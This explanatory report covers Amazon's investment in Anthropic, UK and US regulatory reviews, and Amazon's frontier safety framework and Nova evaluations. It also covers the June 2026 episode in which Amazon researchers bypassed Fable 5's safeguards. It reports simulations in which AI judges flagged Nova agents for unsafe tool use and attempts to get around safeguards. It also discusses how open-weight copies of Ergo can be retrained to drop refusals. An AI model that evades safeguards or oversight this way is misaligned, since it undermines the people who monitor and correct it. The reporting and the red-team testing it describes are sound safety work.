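Anthropic needed computing power quickly. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, and it admitted that consumer growth had made its service less reliable at busy hours. Rather than sell itself to a cloud provider, Anthropic kept its independence, at least formally. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust run by people without a financial interest can elect most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most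 other matters. Amazon will hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. If Amazon sells those shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares.

### Does the money just go round in a circle?

Critics say that Amazon gives Anthropic money, gets it back as cloud revenue and presents that revenue as growth. The FTC staff call this circular spending. In 2023 the criticism was about right, because the $4 billion that Anthropic promised AWS equaled Amazon's investment.

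It is weaker for the 2026 deal. Amazon offered at most $25 billion, which would cover about 23% of a $110 billion commitment. Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere, but it can probably earn much of that from customers. The commitment averages $11 billion a year, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026.

Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, has a much more circular deal than Amazon's. In March 2026 it agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic can't draw any of this as cash and that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt. Amazon invests cash, which Anthropic can spend on salaries or on another company's chips.

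The remaining criticism concerns Amazon's own exposure to Anthropic. Eleven billion dollars a year is only about 6% of AWS's annualized revenue, which Amazon (2026) puts at $184 billion. But AWS's customers had about $364 billion of long-term spending commitments outstanding at the end of March, before the new Anthropic deal, and $110 billion equals 30% of that. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose cloud revenue and the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time.

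### Dependence and influence

The FTC staff also worried that AI developers would find it hard to leave their cloud providers. Software written to run directly on Trainium has to be rewritten for other chips, and Amazon does not sell Trainium to other companies' data centers. A developer that relies on the chip would therefore have to switch hardware and cloud provider together.

Anthropic has guarded against this by making similar deals with Amazon's rivals. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from it. Google has invested $33.3 billion, by Ehsan's figures, and its 2026 agreement caps its stake at 14.99%. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's remaining funding depends instead on Amazon's deliveries. In this respect Amazon's terms are better for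 Anthropic, since a bad year for sales alone would not stop the funding.

Rijo's site, PPC Land, puts Anthropic's computing contracts with the three companies at $269 billion, of which Amazon's share would be about 41%. Losing AWS would be a disaster for Anthropic, but it could turn to other providers. It has done less to reduce its dependence on the big cloud companies as a group. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and all three companies also compete with it.

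Amazon has made a similar deal with OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026 it paid $15 billion for OpenAI preferred stock and committed to buy another $35 billion. It can buy the rest at any time, but must do so if OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States. The obligation lapses at the end of 2028. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion AWS contract, and the two companies agreed to offer services on AWS based on OpenAI's models.

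The OpenAI deal makes it less likely that Amazon is trying to take over Anthropic by stealth. The deal fits Jassy's prediction that customers will use many models, and an investor with up to $50 billion in Anthropic's main rival has little reason to rely on Anthropic alone. But the deal also gives Amazon a financial interest in both companies while it builds its own competing models. Amazon can see how much AWS customers use each company's models, which could help it decide what to build and what to charge.

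Amazon's influence over Anthropic probably comes more from its control of chips that Anthropic needs on time than from its advisory rights. Computing capacity from Google and Microsoft limits that influence but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic couldn't move a million chips' worth of work in a week. Amazon can also act outside the contract, as when Jassy took his concerns about an Anthropic model to US officials in June 2026.

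### Why the UK regulator stopped

The CMA asked for comments on the partnership in April 2024 and opened a formal investigation in August. Its staff had thought there was a reasonable chance the deal would qualify for an in-depth review. On September 27, 2024, the CMA decided that the deal was not a "relevant merger situation", the legal term for a transaction that British merger law covers.

A deal qualifies for CMA review only if two businesses stop being distinct, which can happen when one gains "material influence" over the other's commercial policy, even without a majority of the votes. The deal must also pass one of two size tests. At the time, the first required the target to have more than £70 million of annual sales in the UK, and Anthropic had less. The second required the two companies together to account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK. The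 CMA tried various ways of defining the product and found none under which their combined share reached 25%.

Because the deal met neither size test, the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had consistently denied having any. The CMA noted, however, that a supply contract can create material influence if the AI developer becomes dependent on the supplier, and that rights to consult and advise can contribute to it.

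Computing's headline *CMA clears Amazon's £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic* overstates the result, because the CMA did not rule on whether the deal harmed competition. In the same article, Amazon's spokesperson more accurately welcomed the regulator's "lack of jurisdiction", but also said the investment helps "spur entry and competition in generative AI."

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) found in November that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under UK merger rules either. In March 2025 the CMA closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI. It treated Microsoft as having had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but found that Microsoft had not gone on to gain control.

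Anthropic would have trouble relying on its small size today. Parliament raised the sales threshold to £100 million from January 2025, but Anthropic's British sales would have passed that figure in the first half of 2026 if Britain supplied just 1% of its revenue. If the CMA reviewed the 2026 investments, it would probably have to decide the question about influence that it avoided in 2024.

### What the US inquiry found

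The FTC began its inquiry in January 2024 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it suspects no particular offense. It sent orders to Amazon, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI. It demanded their agreements and their reasons for making them, details of any influence over product releases or governance, and internal studies of the agreements' effects on competition. It also asked what they had told other governments.

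The staff report, released on January 17, 2025, found that the cloud companies had gained large financial stakes and, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, exclusive or preferential treatment, and confidential information. At least one AI developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company could see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another cloud company saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model was competitive.

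The FTC blacked out the names to protect trade secrets, and the report covers three partnerships, so readers can't tell which of the harsher findings apply to Amazon and which to Microsoft or Google. Any of these findings would matter a good deal if it concerned Amazon, which was building its Nova models at the time. The clearest evidence about Amazon in the report is the $4 billion spending commitment, which newspapers had already reported.

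The staff identified three risks to watch: cloud companies might favor their partners when chips were scarce, AI developers might become unable to switch cloud providers, and cloud companies might use confidential information to compete with their partners. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

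The staff said they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. The report did not order Amazon to change anything. Ferguson (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, agreed with part of the report and dissented from part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later.

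The Justice Department came closer to breaking up one of these partnerships in November 2024, when it asked the court in its search monopoly case against Google to make the company sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help larger rivals, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. In Britain, a separate CMA inquiry into the cloud market as a whole recommended in July 2025 that the regulator investigate whether AWS and Microsoft need special conduct rules.

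## Amazon's safety commitments and its warning about an Anthropic model

Amazon made safety commitments to governments between 2023 and 2025 and wrote a framework to carry them out. Most of these commitments are voluntary and cover models that Amazon builds. In June 2026, Jassy warned about an Anthropic model that Amazon sells but did not build. His warning preceded the first US export controls on an AI model already in wide public use.

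### Promises to governments

Selipsky represented Amazon at the White House on July 21, 2023, when seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release, to guard the models' weights, and to report what the models could and could not do. They also agreed to work toward sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded Amazon's Titan.

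That autumn the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. Going by the summary in *AI Safety Summit*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, Amazon mostly described its existing practices, such as model evaluations, security measures and ways to report flaws. The government's list of participants names AWS but no individual.

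In May 2024, Amazon and 15 other companies made further promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish, before the next summit in Paris, the level of danger it would not accept in a model without safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level.

Amazon published its safety framework in February 2025, in time for the AI summit in Paris. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. IBM, Mistral and Samsung signed the safety commitments in Seoul but are not among the twelve.

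### How the Frontier Model Safety Framework works

Amazon promises in the framework not to release a frontier model of its own that reaches a critical capability threshold until suitable safeguards are in place. It sets one threshold for each of three risk areas.

| Risk area | A model crosses the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, with material help beyond public research and tools |
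| Cyberattacks | Help a moderately skilled attacker find new, high-value software flaws and automate attacks on them, again beyond public tools |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that pose severe risks |

Amazon first measures the most dangerous things the model can do, then tests whether the safeguards hold. It uses standard benchmarks, attacks by experts, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

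If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, screen prompts and answers, and make the model resist harmful retraining. It also has to protect the weights from theft. The testers report to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and company lawyers. Amazon's senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. The senior vice president is now DeSantis, who is also responsible for releasing competitive models.

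The framework is narrower than the Seoul promise because it commits Amazon only to not deploying a dangerous model, whereas in Seoul the company had also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop one. The difference matters most for automated research, because a model could build better models inside Amazon without being publicly released. The threshold for automated research is also very high, since a model that did 90% of the researchers' work would not meet it. No threshold covers a model that pursues its own aims, a danger that worries Anthropic's leaders more than Amazon's.

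Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. Its researchers were still using the 2025 text in January 2026, and Amazon does not appear to have revised it since. The text lists the San Francisco AGI lab among Amazon's investments in safety research, so it has been out of date at least since Amazon closed the lab in July.

### The Nova evaluations

Amazon published its first full evaluation in July 2025, more than two months after Nova Premier went on sale. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, who worked in Amazon's own responsible AI team, judged the model safe for public release.

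The biology result was closer to the threshold than that verdict suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected 18%. It answered the other 78, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues count this as a 61% failure rate. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

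The cyber tests included 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find hidden text. Premier showed more knowledge of security than the earlier Nova Pro but solved no more challenges. In one challenge, a content filter stopped Premier before it finished the attack. The test therefore measured the model and its safeguards together, although the framework requires Amazon to measure the model's full ability first.

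METR raised a similar problem with the research tests. It examined Amazon's records of six machine learning tasks and agreed that Premier could not automate AI research. But filters had been running during a separate set of simulations, and METR advised Amazon to repeat some of them with the safeguards off.

In those simulations, groups of AI agents worked on a shared task while AI judges looked for unsafe use of tools or attempts to get around safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of the Premier agents and 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. Amazon responded, correctly, that none of this behavior crossed a threshold. That is not very reassuring, because the thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how often it misbehaves.

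The second evaluation came in January 2026. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger weapons study, in which Nemesys worked with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the threshold overall but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The model also scored 29% on a test of virology lab problems on which expert virologists average 22.1%.

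In the cyberattack tests, Nova 2.0 Lite did 7.5% better than Nova Pro on the capture-the-flag challenges, mostly on the easy ones. Testers also tried it on realistic practice networks, first alone, then with extra information, and finally as a person's assistant, and found only marginal gains. METR relied mainly on results Amazon supplied and again agreed that the model could not automate AI research.

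Both verdicts are plausible, but Amazon set no numerical limit in advance on how much help was acceptable, so it could still have called the model safe if the radiological result had been larger.

### Ergo and safeguards that anyone can remove

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, and by December 5 it did not appear to have published a similar evaluation. It may still do so, since both Nova reports came out after launch. But Amazon promised in the framework to publish safety information in connection with each launch, and a delay matters more for Ergo because Amazon cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

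The framework's safeguards also protect much less once the weights are public. Amazon can screen what people ask Ergo on Bedrock, but anyone running a private copy can leave the filters out. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless when anyone can download them. If Ergo gave the same radiological help as Nova 2.0 Lite, the remedy Amazon used in January would not reach private copies. Amazon wrote its own license for Ergo, but a person planning an attack would ignore it.

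Training the model to refuse works only until somebody retrains it. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better because the model never learns it, though an owner could still teach it later. Amazon says in the framework that its models resist malicious retraining. Ergo needs this safeguard most, but it is hard to combine with Bezos's invitation to "fine-tune it, modify it", because the model has to accept ordinary changes and reject harmful ones.

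Amazon should therefore test a copy of Ergo that its own experts retrained to be dangerous. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 and published the results on the day of release.

### Do the promises bind Amazon?

There is some evidence that they do. Amazon published a framework when several other signatories did not, let outsiders examine its models, and published unflattering findings. It also changed a product because of the radiological result. Amazon also reports voluntarily to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under a G7 process, though its answers in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* partly refer back to Amazon's own framework and the Premier evaluation.

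Some of these promises may also become legal duties. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a report before deploying a new frontier model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

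But SB 53 counts a model as frontier only if training it took more than 10^26 calculations, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. The developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Amazon's revenue is far above that, but Ergo's training may not have taken enough calculations for either duty to apply. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use, and Ergo uses only some of its 1.1 trillion parameters at a time. If it uses 50 billion, reaching the limit would have taken about 330 trillion training tokens, far more than developers have usually reported. European law is more likely to apply to Ergo, because the EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is ten times lower. Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025.

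The case against Amazon's framework is that Amazon wrote the thresholds, runs most of the tests, chooses much of what outsiders see, makes the final decision, and can rewrite the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the industry's frameworks for having "weak teeth". It faults five other developers because their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Amazon's framework also lacks numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, though it names the executives who must see the results.

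Outside researchers have given low scores to AI companies across the industry. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies that signed the commitments, including Amazon, on what they had disclosed. The average was just over 50% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit between 8% and 35%. Both studies reward public disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would score badly, which could partly explain the 17%.

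The framework's biggest gap is that it does not apply to models Amazon only sells or funds, which include the most capable ones on Bedrock. AWS still accepts some responsibility for them. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS considers its duties to "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases models. For Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, AWS (2026) describes extra rules on data retention, safety review and access, and safeguards the two companies built together. But Anthropic set those rules, and Amazon's framework sets no level of danger at which AWS would refuse to sell another company's model.

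Overall, the framework binds Amazon about as tightly as its leaders want, except where the law takes over.

### The warning about Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, to a small group of companies that included Amazon. On June 9 it released two successors built on the same underlying model. It offered Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards against misuse, to everyone. AWS put Fable 5 on sale the same day and advertised its "strong safeguards" (AWS, 2026).

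Amazon researchers got past those safeguards within days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the risk to banks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other labs'. He later ranked cybersecurity as AI's most urgent danger.

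On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide by 10 p.m.

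Accounts of Amazon's role differ. Herrera and Nolan give one account from people familiar with Amazon, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays another from Politico. The Washington Post reported that officials were already seeking controls.

| Account | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A chance remark | Two people familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan | Jassy mentioned the finding on a planned White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent |
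| A request for feedback | A person familiar with Amazon's discussions, quoted by Politico | The government had asked Amazon for its view of the new model |
| Controls already wanted | The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan | The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out |

The first two accounts could both be true if officials had asked for Amazon's opinion and Jassy gave it during a call on another subject. Amazon's spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", but would not discuss details. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

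The third account concerns the government's motives and probably explains the speed of the response. Anthropic had upset security officials by adding about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that the officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the government suspected of links to China. Jassy's warning therefore gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted to do.

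The two sides also disagree about the last hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and had received no earlier warning of a national security concern.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would, if everyone did it, "essentially halt all new model deployments". In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, which supported its first point. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check it.

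If Anthropic is right, Amazon's finding would not have crossed the cyber threshold in Amazon's own framework, which applies only to help beyond what public tools offer. Even if Jassy is worried about the weaker models too, controls on one company's models were a poor way to address a concern about all models.

Jassy had good reason to speak up. In 2023 Amazon had agreed to work toward sharing this kind of information with governments. Amazon also told Anthropic about the problem, and Jassy had little to gain financially from a ban, since AWS was selling Fable 5 and Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic. The timing is easier to criticize. Security researchers usually give a developer time to fix a flaw before telling others about it, but Jassy went to Bessent two days after the launch. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration,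 though not necessarily that controls would follow.

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter succeeds more than 99% of the time in blocking the technique Amazon found, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

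Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for such bypasses. It would rate how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

Ergo would be an awkward case for that scale. It beats GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on Amazon's software tests, and both of those models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Programming and hacking are different skills, but they overlap a good deal. The owner of a private copy of Ergo can also retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Amazon could defend the release as Anthropic defended Fable 5, by showing that other available models can already do the same things.
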